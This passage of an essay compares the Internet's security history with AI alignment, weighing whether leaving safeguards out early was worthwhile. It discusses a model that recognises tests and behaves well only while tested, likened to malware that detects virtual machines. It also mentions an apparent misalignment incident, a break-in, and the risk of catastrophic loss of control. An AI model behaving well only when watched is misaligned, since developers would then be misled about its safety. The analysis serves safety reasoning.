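The Internet's failures were costly, but people could recover from them. The Morris worm and the AS 7007 accident each prompted new precautions. The worms and viruses of the early 2000s were much more expensive, and Bucknall and colleagues write that Love Bug, Code Red and Mydoom took billions of dollars to combat. Still, over decades, engineers had time to learn from one failure before the next.

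*Security Mindset* doubts that alignment researchers will have this chance, because the first serious failure of a superhuman AI could kill everyone. If so, the precedent understates the danger, since a late repair to the Internet was expensive but still possible. The post offers little evidence that events will go this way, and acknowledges having "only my intuition" about the chain of events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that some experts think the less well-established risks, which include loss of control, are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months.

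People have survived the misalignment failures so far and could study them. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by building the test on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, much as networks added filters after the AS 7007 incident. If dangerous behaviour grows gradually with capability, developers may learn from many such failures before the stakes become extreme.

Small failures are useful warnings of a large one only if they resemble it. Williams-King and colleagues point to malicious software that checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use for testing, and behaves harmlessly if it is. A model that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test, so its good record could mislead the developers relying on it. The Internet's protocols, by contrast, work the same way in tests as in use. A router that accepts false routes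 does so in a laboratory too, which is why Bellovin could find so many flaws by reading the specifications and thinking about them.

### Whether leaving security out was a good bargain

Some people would question whether the Internet's designers made a mistake. Vint Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula argue in BLOG@CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* that TCP/IP succeeded because it was lightweight, practical and easy to deploy everywhere, and that engineers could add to it later without replacing the whole system. None of their seven lessons for AI is specifically about security, although one mentions failures under adversarial inputs. Clark, who is more troubled by the Internet's harms, still tells Woods that its benefits have outweighed them. Gabriel makes a similar case for C in "worse is better".

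The benefits may well have been larger than the harms, but that does not show that leaving security out was worthwhile. The alternative was a somewhat more secure Internet that arrived later, and perhaps lost to a rival. Let b be the yearly benefit of the Internet, and d the number of years by which security would have delayed it. Let h be the yearly harm, T the number of years it has lasted, and q the share of it that early security would have prevented. Leaving security out was a good bargain if

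b·d > q·h·T

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that security failures cost consumers between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP each year. The estimate is rough at best, and the same passage puts the national cost at "millions of dollars annually", although 0.9% of US GDP is more than $250 billion. Suppose the harm was 0.9% a year for 30 years, the benefit was 5% a year, and adding security would have caused a two-year delay. The total benefit is then 150% of one year's GDP and the total harm 27%, so Clark's judgement is easily correct. But the delay would have forfeited only 10% in benefits, so omitting security was worthwhile only if early protections would have prevented less than about 37% of the harm. If the harm was 4.1% a year, that threshold falls to about 8%.

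The benefit and the delay in this example are invented, and nobody knows q. Much online crime relies on deceiving people, and signed packets would not have stopped it. Encrypting everything in 1978 might have delayed the network by far more than two years, or ended the project. Less disruptive measures look better. Berkeley's programmers could have chosen less predictable sequence numbers and stopped treating an address as proof of identity, with almost no effect on the network's growth.

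The trade-off is different for alignment, partly because skipping alignment work does not clearly speed adoption. A model with no post-training is hard to use, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 off the market because of how it behaved. The pressure to release a model without fixing its failures applies mainly to failures that customers don't see. In those cases, a company that releases sooner receives much of the benefit, b·d, while other people bear most of the harm. And if severe misalignment could do permanent damage, h·T has no obvious upper limit, so even a small q could justify a long delay.
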